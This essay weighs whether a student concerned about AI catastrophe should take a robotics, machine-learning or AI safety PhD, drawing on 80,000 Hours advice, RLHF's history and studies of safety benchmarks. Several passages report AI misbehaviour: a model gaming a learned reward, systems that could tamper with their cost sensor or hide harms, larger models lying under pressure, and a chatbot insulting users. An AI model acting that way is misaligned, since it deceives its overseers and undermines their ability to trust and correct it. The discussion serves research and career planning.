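# Choosing between AI safety research and robotics or machine-learning research as a student worried about AI risk

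## The choice and the terms it turns on

Some machine-learning students believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want to spend their careers making one less likely. They can go straight into AI safety research, or they can train first in robotics or general machine learning, where they would learn many of the same skills but might bring the systems they fear a little closer. Researchers and careers advisers have publicly debated this choice since at least 2018. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much one doctoral student speeds up a field, and partly about how much harm it is acceptable to risk for good training.

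In *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, describes the worry that very capable AI systems may pursue goals nobody intended and carry out plans that leave people unable to steer events. Governments or other actors may also misuse systems that do exactly as they are told. Precautions against either danger take time, because researchers have to find methods that work and companies and governments then have to adopt them. If capable systems arrive sooner, people will have finished less of that work. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours calls this simple argument "very powerful" but allows for exceptions. For instance, if AI research slows while the world's computing power keeps growing, later progress could be faster and leave less time to adapt.

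A student in the last year of a computer science degree who is worried about AI risk might have three offers. A well-known robotics group offers a PhD in robot learning. A professor little known in the field offers a PhD on AI safety. A safety organisation offers a three-month research fellowship that starts the same autumn as the PhDs, so accepting it means asking a university to hold a PhD place for a year or giving up both PhDs.

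### What each offer involves

Robot learning means training robots from data instead of programming their movements by hand. In the robotics group, the student might steer a mechanical arm by remote control through the same task a few hundred times, then train a neural network to imitate the recordings. Or the student might let a simulated robot learn by trial and error, with a reward for each success, which is called reinforcement learning (RL). The student then runs the task many times on a real robot, counts the successes, and tries to find out why something that worked in simulation fails on the physical machine. The student also spends a good part of the week working on cameras, grippers and cables. The results go into conference papers and eventually a thesis.

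80,000 Hours places safety research on a spectrum from empirical work (experiments on current systems) to theoretical work (mathematical and conceptual reasoning about future ones). Theoretical researchers may spend much of their time proving theorems, and there are fewer jobs for them. Empirical researchers mostly write code to build and run tests of whether a model is safe. The daily work of an empirical safety PhD would therefore be much like that of any other machine-learning doctorate, though the experiments would address different questions. A good deal of relevant academic work isn't labelled as safety research. For example, an ordinary machine-learning group can study why a network produces the outputs it does, or study inputs designed to cause errors.

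80,000 Hours estimates that either doctorate takes four to six years, with long stretches of working alone and little feedback. The student's quality of life and how much they learn both depend on the supervisor, who is hard to judge in advance. The organisation suggests asking a supervisor's current and former students frank questions. For the student with the three offers, the answers matter more than the professor's fame. A little-known supervisor with time to spare may teach more than a famous one who is always travelling, or may lack the experience to tell a good project from a bad one, and former students will know which is the case.

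Money for computing also limits what a PhD student can do day to day. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, written by someone who left a doctorate, describes regularly dropping ideas for experiments for lack of computing power. That is one person's experience, but the limit would most affect a safety PhD that studies large models.

A research fellowship lasts a few months. A fellow typically works full time on one small project under an experienced mentor, alongside other fellows, and finishes with a write-up or a talk. One example is the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, whose mentors focus mainly on empirical research, according to 80,000 Hours. A fellowship can give the student a reference, contacts in the field and an early sense of whether the work suits them. It doesn't lead to a degree, and three months is too short to fail at a hard problem and start again.

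### Capabilities, safety and counterfactual impact

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems better at tasks. Safety research is technical work whose main aim is to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from pursuing goals nobody intended. A single project can meet both definitions, because the first depends on its effect and the second on its aim. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a system's behaviour and training rewards what they prefer. 80,000 Hours notes that many people count RLHF as a safety technique, and that it has also arguably sped up the whole field by making models more useful.

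Much of robot learning falls in between, as capability-adjacent research, meaning it may advance general AI even though that is not its aim. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though sources define it differently. Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are those that develop the most capable general models.

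Career capital is anything that increases what a person can do later, such as skills, credentials, contacts and reputation. 80,000 Hours holds that it can matter more than direct impact early in a career, since junior people's work usually changes little and they have many years left to use what they learn. The organisation also lists character as a component, because jobs and colleagues shape what people believe. A place that teaches someone a great deal may therefore still leave them worse equipped for safety work if they stop caring about safety.

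Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the student would write four useful papers in the robotics group, and the next applicant in line would write three. By taking the place, the student adds one paper to robotics, though the exact difference also depends on what the other applicant does elsewhere. Similarly, if someone equally able would have taken the safety PhD, the student adds less to safety than the thesis alone would suggest.

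### How the advice developed

Andrew Critch, a researcher concerned with extreme risks from AI, gave an early version of the advice to train first in an e-mail that a colleague posted as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* (2018). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final.) Critch objected to the general practice of sending people who care about safety into capabilities research, mainly because he feared they would start to pretend that their work was relevant to safety. He made an exception for very junior researchers who use general AI research to build skill. He advised individuals considering a career in AI to attend a good graduate school, first learn whatever helps them personally to understand safety, and try to contribute only once they are ready. On that advice, the student could take either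 PhD, provided they did not present early robotics papers as safety research.

The most detailed collection of opinions is 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*. Its Portuguese edition, *Conselhos anônimos* by Hilton (2022), dates the survey to October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours picked the 22 people it thought best informed, choosing ones it knew to hold a range of views. It asked them to write down whether they thought someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities, or should avoid them. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers in full, lightly edited and without names.

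This design is useful for finding out which arguments exist, but for little else. Because the organisers chose people for their variety, the number of replies on each side doesn't show how common a view is among AI researchers, or even among safety researchers. 80,000 Hours claims only that the 11 replies probably represent the range of views in the larger group. Half of that group did not answer, and how they differ from those who did is unknown. Respondents may have been franker because they were anonymous, but readers can't tell whether those who defend jobs at AI companies hold such jobs themselves.

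The question also fits the student's case only loosely. 80,000 Hours asked about roles that advance capabilities, in the broad sense of making AI systems better at some specific skills, and most respondents wrote with AI companies in mind. Robot learning would count under that definition, but hardly anyone discussed such work. Only Expert 6 gave advice specifically to students, which was to choose the project that will teach them the most, because most student projects end up mattering very little.

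80,000 Hours drew on the survey for its review of jobs at frontier AI companies, first published in June 2023 as *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*. It originally said that "many roles" had high potential to reduce risk, and listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance among the advantages. In August 2024 it substantially revised the review, changing "many roles" to "some roles" and warning that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably should not be a big reason for joining. In the forum edition of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours explained that events over the previous year had made it more concerned. The review describes several, all at OpenAI: the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returned and replaced the board; senior safety staff resigned, citing a lack of support; and the company had used financial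 pressure to make departing employees promise not to criticise it. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours now finds it "pretty reasonable" to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI that could transform society, but it does not treat the rule as always decisive. It lists academic research groups among the alternatives that offer good career capital with less risk of harm.

By 2026 the emphasis had moved to speed. In an interview that Qureshi (2026) recorded on 7 May, Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, sketched three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argued that people should weigh the urgency against their own career stage, since a new graduate has far less leverage today than a senior official. In his plan for moving into AI risk work, which takes months, people start with a short course of reading, then ask target organisations how they could help,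 apply widely, including for fellowships, and build one piece of work to show employers. 80,000 Hours also stresses urgency in *What should you do next?*, which draws on sources from 2026 and tells employees of frontier companies that they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon".

Critch and Todd differ less than they seem to on how long preparation takes. Critch assumed people would spend time in graduate school, while Todd said they could get into new roles in a couple of months, but Todd had just been describing operations, communications and policy work. For people who want to lead technical research, 80,000 Hours still calls a PhD "practically the default" in its guide, although it says exceptionally talented people have moved into safety from other quantitative fields in under a year.

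Nearly all of this is expert judgement from a fairly small circle. 80,000 Hours bases its company review on three surveys of people it regards as experts. Rohin Shah, who runs AGI safety at Google DeepMind, gave feedback on both that review and the guide to safety research. The organisation also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties don't show that the advice is wrong, but they do mean that agreement between two of these sources is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. None of the publications tracks students who took different routes and compares what they went on to do, which is the evidence the student would most like to have.

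### Four positions

The advisers' answers fall roughly into four camps, with some people standing between them.

Some people argue that anyone worried about AI should stay out of capabilities work, or at least keep its results private, because advances in capabilities leave less time for safety research. Experts 3, 5 and 9 in the survey come closest to this view.

Another view is that people early in their careers should learn wherever they will learn most and switch to safety later. Critch takes this view when advising individuals, as do Experts 1, 4 and 10 in their replies, though Expert 4 attaches conditions. Karnofsky gives a cautious version on his blog, Cold Takes, where he says that people who haven't found an AI-related job that is a great fit should, if necessary, build their skills outside AI while they wait for one.

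A third view, which Expert 8 argues at greatest length, is that the field is better off with concerned people throughout it, because safety will need knowledge and allies from many specialties.

Expert 6 favors judging each project by its likely effects and thinks the label "capabilities" is a poor guide to whether a project does good or harm.

The camps would rank the three offers differently. The avoidance camp would recommend the safety PhD or the fellowship, and would accept the robotics PhD only if its results had little bearing on general AI. A learn-first adviser would look for the group that trains people best, might well choose the robotics group, and would want the student to have a plan for leaving it. Those who want concerned people throughout the field could consider the robotics PhD worth doing even if the student never switched to safety research. Under Expert 6's approach,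 the student can't rank the offers without knowing whether the robotics thesis would be about, say, a better way for one arm to pick up cups or a better way to train large general models that happen to control robots.

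## Which robotics and learning projects advance general AI, and which advance safety

The effect on general AI can differ more between two theses from the same robotics group than between a typical robotics thesis and a typical safety thesis. Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey, who distrusts the label "capabilities", accepts that such work is probably harmful on average but suggests asking six questions about any particular project. Five are about the project's effects on the arrival of AGI, other people's investment, the speed of change once AGI is near, misalignment (systems pursuing goals nobody intended) and safety research. The sixth is about how the researchers will use and disclose the results.

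### Six questions about a project

Whether a project affects when AGI arrives depends on whether it is what Expert 6 calls AGI-bottleneck work, which removes an obstacle directly in the way of AGI. The largest category is work that makes it cheaper to train large models with a broad understanding of the world. Researchers can do this with better architectures, better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network's weights), less precise arithmetic or better hardware. Some of this work matters less than it seems to, because it only suits today's chips and models or because other groups are doing much the same thing. Expert 6 would not count most academic machine learning as bottleneck work.

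A project can also speed up AGI indirectly, by persuading other people to invest in bottleneck work or train larger models. A robot video that millions of people watch might do this even if the method behind it is old. Expert 6 says some capabilities work may instead draw people into safety research, depending on how the researchers present it.

Considering how fast change would be near AGI can lead to the opposite conclusion. If companies already spend heavily on large models, they have less room to increase spending suddenly when AGI is close. Institutions and safety researchers would then have more time to learn from systems just short of AGI. Expert 6 sees limits to this benefit, since extra spending usually pays for some bottleneck work too, and a good deal of safety research doesn't need the most capable models. One thesis will hardly affect worldwide spending, so a student can usually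 ignore this question.

Expert 6 argues that research can make AI more useful without adding much misalignment risk. For example, training a language model to follow instructions makes it more useful but barely improves the underlying model's understanding of the world, which many researchers regard as a main driver of that risk. By the same reasoning, improving a robot's grip on a cup adds less risk than improving its understanding of what people want and how they will react.

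Some capabilities work makes new safety research possible. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer, which requires systems that can argue well. Other capabilities work produces models that can help with safety research. Theoretical work and interpretability (the study of how a network produces its outputs) depend less on advances in capabilities.

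The experts disagree most sharply about disclosure. Expert 6 thinks researchers can sometimes remove most of the harm by limiting how they use or publish a result, though such plans are fragile and can also reduce the safety benefit. Expert 3 would accept capabilities research only when a team keeps it strictly private and can hold back unsafe systems. Expert 3 also expects that most teams that promise to become secretive later will have published the essential clues by then. Expert 5 thinks it is unacceptable to publish any capabilities advance. A doctoral student can hardly satisfy Expert 3 or Expert 5, because universities expect a public thesis and future employers look for papers.

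Expert 6's own conclusions are milder and somewhat inconsistent. The expert would avoid bottleneck work that lacks a clear safety benefit or careful safeguards, even if it teaches a great deal, but tells students to pick whatever teaches them the most. Both pieces of advice apply to a student whose group develops cheaper ways to train large models. The exemption for students depends on their projects being small, so it is weakest for someone who works with a frontier company or whose method many others are likely to copy.

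Expert 8 doubts that people can foresee what a project will lead to, which all six questions assume. Mechanistic interpretability was marginal in the safety field several years before the survey, but by 2022 many people considered it promising in the long term. Expert 8 expects the same to happen with areas that now look like capabilities work, such as robustness and continual learning. Expert 8 also warns that even a pure gain in safety can do harm if it hides evidence of a deeper problem or encourages a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Expert 9 thinks safety work often advances capabilities, while capabilities work rarely helps safety except by accident. Neither expert counts cases, so a student can't settle the question from the survey.

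### Where progress comes from now

In the August 2024 revision of its review of frontier companies, 80,000 Hours ranked kinds of capabilities work by how much they probably speed up progress. It put scaling first, meaning larger models with more data and computing power. It thought better architectures, other improvements to algorithms and better data might also matter substantially. It put work done after the main training run last, such as fine-tuning a finished model or building applications on it. It described this ranking as its impression, and reasoned that scale, data and algorithms would shape the next generation of models more than fine-tuning would. It also noted that better products attract investment, which pays for more fundamental work.

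The bottom of that ranking soon went out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone, applied to a model that had finished its main training run, raised the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. This kind of training rewards answers that a program can verify, such as a number or code that passes tests. DeepSeek also used its reasoning model's answers to train smaller models, which spread the gains beyond the original model.

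"Post-training" is now too broad a category to rank. Large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems ranks near the top for advancing general AI, next to scaling, while tuning a model to one firm's customer-service style still does little. This matters to students of robot learning because reinforcement learning used to be mainly a speciality of games and robotics, and improving it can now mean working on a bottleneck to AGI.

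### Four projects

Suppose the student's thesis in the robotics group is a controller for a four-legged robot. The student would train a small neural network in simulation, often with thousands of copies of the robot running at once, and would vary the ground's friction and the body's weight so that the network also works on a real floor. The finished network turns joint angles and balance readings into motor commands. It doesn't process language or represent anything beyond the robot's body and the ground, so a developer of large models could take little from it. For work this far from AGI, Expert 6 thinks the most important effects will probably be those on the student's learning and on the real-world problem, such as whether the robot will inspect pipelines or carry weapons.

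Projects on large vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are harder to judge. Developers usually start with a model pre-trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Google DeepMind did this with RT-2 in 2023, encoding movements in the same form as text, and in 2025 it built Gemini Robotics on its general model Gemini 2.0. Most of these robots' general ability therefore comes from the pre-trained model. A thesis that teaches one of them to fold towels with a new gripper does little to improve general models. But a thesis on a cheaper way to train the whole model, or on learning physical cause and effect from ordinary video, could improve them, and would be bottleneck work even if every experiment involved a robot. Impressive demonstrations of these models may also attract investment,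 probably more than a locomotion controller would.

Sample-efficient reinforcement learning aims to reach the same performance with fewer trials, which matters in robotics because real robots are slow and break. Some methods rely on facts about a particular machine, such as the symmetry of its left and right legs, and will stay in robotics. Others are general, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017 after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later used PPO to train language models with human feedback. If a student's general method would also save computing power in training a large language model, the thesis is the closest of these examples to what Expert 6 advises people to avoid, unless many groups are already about to publish something equivalent.

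The student might reasonably hope, from the word "safe" in its name, that safe reinforcement learning with constraints offers robotics training and safety research in one degree. How much of both it offers depends on how the method works.

### What constrained reinforcement learning can guarantee

In ordinary reinforcement learning the system looks for the policy (its rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected reward. The constrained version adds a second signal, a cost, and a limit on it:

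maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the total reward in a run, C is the total cost, E is the average over many runs, and d is the limit the designer sets. For a robot arm that puts cups on a shelf, the reward might be 1 for each run that ends with the cup in place, and the cost might be 1 for each hard collision.

Suppose a fast policy succeeds in 95% of runs and averages 0.4 collisions per run, while a careful policy succeeds in 85% and averages 0.08. If the limit is 0.1, only the careful policy qualifies. A common training method finds it by maximising the success rate minus a penalty for each collision. With a penalty of 0.2, the fast policy still scores higher, 0.87 against 0.834. The algorithm keeps raising the penalty while average collisions exceed the limit, and at 0.5 the careful policy wins by 0.81 to 0.75. If collisions fall well below the limit, the algorithm lowers the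 penalty again so that the policy doesn't become more cautious than necessary.

The guarantee covers only the average number of collisions per run. A robot that has no collisions in 99 runs and ten in the hundredth also averages 0.1, so some researchers instead limit collisions in the worst few percent of runs. A robot that learns by trial and error may also break the limit many times before it learns to stay within it, unless it trains in simulation or a separate safeguard can stop the arm.

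For the student's purpose, constrained training has a more basic limit, which is that someone has to write down the cost and the sensors have to detect it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of safety benchmarks, lists a related warning among the usual arguments for alignment research: a system that optimises some variables will often push unconstrained ones to extreme values. A robot trained with a cost for collisions avoids them but may still block a fire exit. Worries about advanced AI centre on harms that nobody listed, or that a capable system conceals from whatever measures them, and constrained training alone solves neither problem.

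The mathematics of constrained reinforcement learning (RL) carries over to general models. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues trained a language model using a learned helpfulness score as the reward and a learned harmfulness score as the cost. *SafeVLA* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained learning to a vision-language-action model in simulated homes, and reported lowering the cost of safety violations by more than 80% compared with the best earlier method, with no loss of task success. Both projects still relied on people to define harm. A constrained-RL thesis would come closer to the central safety problem if it studied how to learn costs from people who disagree or can't foresee every danger, or what happens when a system can interfere with the sensor that measures its cost. A thesis that improves the trade-off between reward and cost on a standard obstacle course would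 be useful for robots and good practice in careful experiments, but it would have little bearing on misaligned general systems.

### How RLHF went from simulated robots to products

Researchers developed RLHF largely with safety in mind, and first showed it working partly on simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train behaviour that people recognise when they see it but can't easily write a reward for, such as a backflip. A person watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the better one. From these choices a network learned to predict a reward r for each clip, on the assumption that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

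e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The predicted chance that the person prefers one clip to another is 50% when their rewards are equal and about 88% when the first leads by two points. A simulated one-legged robot practised to raise its predicted reward while the person kept comparing new clips. It learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models, including ChatGPT. People concerned about AI risk have since argued over whether the original research was a mistake. Paul Christiano defended it in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need to put basic solutions into practice before they can work productively on harder alignment problems, and that more ambitious proposals need the same ingredients, especially a way to learn from human judgements that are expensive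 to collect. He thought RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that if safety researchers had avoided the method, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer and progress would later have come more abruptly.

A critic commenting on the essay replied that RLHF was roughly the only thing that distinguished ChatGPT from GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free assistant that anyone could talk to, and because the public hadn't noticed how much the underlying models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training on good written dialogues would have had much the same effect as RLHF.

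Both sides looked for evidence to distinguish between these explanations. Commenters compared two OpenAI models from before ChatGPT's release: text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on examples that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003, which it had trained with PPO against a learned reward. Christiano considered the difference real but modest. Several commenters saw that the comparison can't settle the matter, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data. The critic then pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had insulted users in early 2023. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, its failures would show that the substitutes weren't good enough to sell, but the claim about its training was an outsider's guess.

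Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing on the size of the effect. Christiano accepted the critic's figure of $10 billion as plausible once it was clear that this was a share of total AI investment of perhaps $200–500 billion. He estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion would do more harm than average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI.

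Much of the remaining disagreement was about what would have happened anyway. Christiano said that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him. The critic answered that Schulman had safety motives himself and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help companies sell AI. Another commenter thought Christiano was being inconsistent, since if others would have done the work regardless, its benefits weren't his doing either. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner or in a different form, and that people have to weigh the benefits of it happening sooner against the harms. This is a fair answer, but it means that nobody can dismiss the harms because they would have happened anyway and still count all the benefits.

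RLHF also has faults as a safety method. A model can find an easy way to score well on a learned reward that only approximates what people want. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of a language model that OpenAI rewarded for positive sentiment. The model learned to turn every prompt into a description of a wedding party, because that subject scored as the most positive.

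Expert 6's questions would have had reassuring answers for the 2017 project. Its experiments used small simulated robots and video games, did not help train large models, and had a clear safety purpose. Most of the acceleration that critics complain about came five years later, because of a product's effect on investors. A student in a robotics laboratory is unlikely to foresee this, but asking whether a method would also make a general model easier to sell would at least have raised the possibility.

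### Checking whether a safety measure tracks capability

The student could make the opposite mistake in the safety PhD and spend years improving something that larger models would have improved anyway. Ren and colleagues tested how often safety benchmarks measure this kind of improvement. They define safetywashing as misrepresenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety, whether or not anyone intends it.

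The researchers began with 26 chat models and their scores on 12 capability benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position along it was its capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated how closely the models' ranking matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. They also compared the safety rankings with a ranking by the computing power used to train each model, where they could estimate it.

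A few of their results for chat models appear below. Higher benchmark scores always mean safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
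| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text that provokes harmful answers | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

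For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so QuALITY and ETHICS track general capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low, and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. The negative correlations matter just as much to a student, because they mark problems that got worse as models improved and that further scaling is unlikely to fix by itself. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary for other safety researchers, recommends working on problems that scale doesn't solve.

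A project can still be useful despite a high correlation, because the correlation describes differences between models, whereas a safety researcher often changes one model and looks for an improvement. For example, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but researchers can still use it to compare two ways of adjusting a single model's confidence. Ren and colleagues accept this but expect people to ignore limits on how a benchmark should be used once it becomes popular, as happened in image recognition research. They prefer measures that exclude accuracy by design, such as root-mean-square calibration error, which has only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

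They also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Their study leaves out interpretability and the detection of hidden triggers in models, which had no established benchmarks at the time. They go beyond their evidence when they call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for safety research. They show that verbal arguments poorly predict which benchmarks will correlate with capability, but they did not test whether theory helps researchers notice dangers that have no benchmark yet, and they grant that speculation can be useful for that.

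Later studies mostly support the narrower point that capable models aren't automatically safe. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty, saying what one believes, from accuracy, believing what is true. Accuracy correlated 87.3% with training compute across 27 models, but larger models still lied under pressure, and no model in the main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between how highly people rate a model in general use and how reliably it avoids harmful actions. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average safety score was 0.09 lower.

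Other follow-ups show how easily such correlations mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four safety benchmarks for AI agents, run on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The link between R-Judge results and capability depended on the scoring rule. Balanced accuracy, which counts both kinds of record equally, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test. The share of safe records correctly labelled safe correlated at only 0.16, down from 0.85 when the team had tested nine models. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, vanished among 18. R-Judge's headline score was also flawed, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 models.

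*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a common bias test, correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. This accuracy score is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

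The student can use this method before committing to a thesis topic. If a proposed safety score rises steadily from small models to large ones, scaling will probably raise it further without the student's help. The check needs a few dozen models, since Wang and colleagues show that seven or nine can establish little. It would also suit robot safety. Google DeepMind released a benchmark called ASIMOV alongside Gemini Robotics in 2025 that tests whether models recognise dangerous situations and instructions. ASIMOV resembles ETHICS in this respect, so high scores may partly reflect a larger underlying model. Whether a robot would carry out an instruction it recognises as dangerous is a separate question, and more likely to need its own research.

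### The claim that safety research does net harm

Some critics object to technical safety research even when it measures the right thing. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), a writer who posts as Remmelt argues against doing such research at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. He doubts that researchers can invent general methods for containing AI systems as fast as engineers make the systems more complex. He argues that methods for inspecting and steering models also help companies turn them into products, and that studies of dangerous abilities may give colleagues ideas for building them. He adds that managers under competitive pressure can redirect safety staff to other work, and that having a safety team helps a company recruit idealists and win over politicians.

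*Safety isn't safety without a social model* applies part of this argument to technical safety research wherever it is done. When research makes AI better at doing what people want, companies almost always use it to ship products sooner, and the essay argues that technical advances in safety sometimes leave humanity less safe. It doesn't conclude that speed is always bad. Its author was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because this helped the public come to grips with AI.

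*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the probability of catastrophe) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It argues that without regulation, companies can choose whether to adopt safety methods. Adopting them slows cautious companies down, and the reckless companies that don't adopt them pull ahead, because a company with better AI also improves it faster. The essay concludes that a reckless company is most likely to lead where safety research is strong and regulation is weak.

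These objections conflict when applied to a single project. If a safety method makes products better, as RLHF did, reckless companies will want it too, so it speeds up the whole industry without giving them an advantage. If it makes products slower or more expensive, only cautious companies may use it, but it doesn't speed anyone up. A critic therefore has to say which kind of method a project will produce. The argument about reckless companies also holds only if safety methods hold cautious companies back enough to change who leads, and the essay doesn't measure that effect.

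Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours told Remmelt that the organisation disagrees and thinks a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, can be the best next step for some of its readers. Another commenter argued that the companies may well develop superintelligence with or without safety researchers, and that it is better if safety researchers take part. In the parallel discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked Remmelt whether the companies should then spend less on safety. He said he would welcome staff who narrowed what the systems are for, as engineers do with other machines, but would rather the companies hired nobody for safety roles that are close to ceremonial. The reader answered that it was far from obvious that company safety research is ceremonial. Neither cited evidence about how often a safety team's findings have changed a product.

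Remmelt's points about managers and company publicity apply much less to a student choosing a safety PhD, because a university won't reassign a doctoral student to product work. The argument about products still applies, since companies read published papers. It applies most to methods that make models more obedient and pleasant to use, and least to tests that show when a model is dangerous. Regulators can use these tests too, and if they make the tests compulsory, a reckless company also has to pass them.

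## How much one more researcher speeds up a field

An engineering graduate choosing between robotics research and founding hardware start-ups posted a rough estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose a robotics problem takes 600 researcher-years to solve and 400 people are already working on it. They will need 1.5 years. If the graduate joins them, the 401 people will need about 1.496 years, which is 1.37 days less.

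The same sum works for any problem. If it takes W researcher-years and N people share the work, they need T = W/N years, and one more person saves

W/N − W/(N + 1) = W / (N(N + 1)) years

To save that time, the newcomer has to work until the problem is solved, which takes W/(N + 1) years. Dividing the time saved by the time worked gives 1/N, so each year of one person's work moves the field forward by 1/N of a year, or about 22 hours in a field of 400 people. This doesn't depend on W, so the student needs to know how many people are working on the problem but not how hard it is.

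The graduate then supposed that solving three such problems in a career would help 50 start-ups each time, which comes to about 205 start-up-days. The graduate compared this with founding five successful companies that each brought an idea to market a year early, for a total of five years of progress. A commenter questioned the unit, arguing that someone who cares about reducing suffering, for example, should first ask which causes reduce it and then compare jobs, because progress in robotics isn't their goal. The objection is stronger for a student worried about AI, who may consider faster progress harmful. The formula gives the size of a change in the field's speed, but the student still has to decide whether that change is good. The formula also applies only if the student adds to the number of researchers instead of taking a place that someone else would have filled.

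### Crowding, talent and relevance

A field of 400 researchers produces less than 400 times as much as one researcher would, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time keeping up with it. Economists allow for this, as the graduate's sum does not, by making a field's output proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) usually lies between 0 and 1. One more person then raises output by a fraction of about λ/N instead of 1/N.

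*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 to estimate how fast technology would advance if AI greatly increased the amount of research. At that value, the graduate would save about one day on the robotics problem. But λ is hard to estimate, because output per researcher can fall either when researchers get in each other's way or when the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth in the whole economy between 1930 and 2015 fits λ = 1 if β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 3.1, and λ = 3/4 if β is 2.4. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. That ratio is 0.32 in the first case and 0.31 in the second, so the historical record gives little basis for choosing between them.

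Other evidence at least supports a λ below 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, reports that a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves found fairly strong diminishing returns to putting more into research. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) also finds diminishing returns, using a mathematical model in which researchers either make advances or catch up on other people's, and each has to catch up more often as the number of researchers grows. At the level of single projects, *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) found that scientists' output rises less than in proportion to their number of coauthors, probably because large collaborations take a lot of work to manage. None of these studies measured robot learning or AI safety, so 3/4 is a placeholder, and 1/2 would also be defensible.

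Researchers also differ in ability. If q is a person's productivity relative to the field's average, the gain becomes λq/N. The graduate expected not to be exceptional, and newcomers usually start well below average. For some, q may even be negative at first, if supervising them takes away more research than they add. This matters in safety research, where 80,000 Hours says jobs are hard to get because there are too few managers.

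For a student whose concern is AGI, faster robotics matters only as far as AGI depends on it. Let s be the share of progress towards AGI that comes from the student's field. Each year of work then brings AGI forward by

s × λ × q / N years

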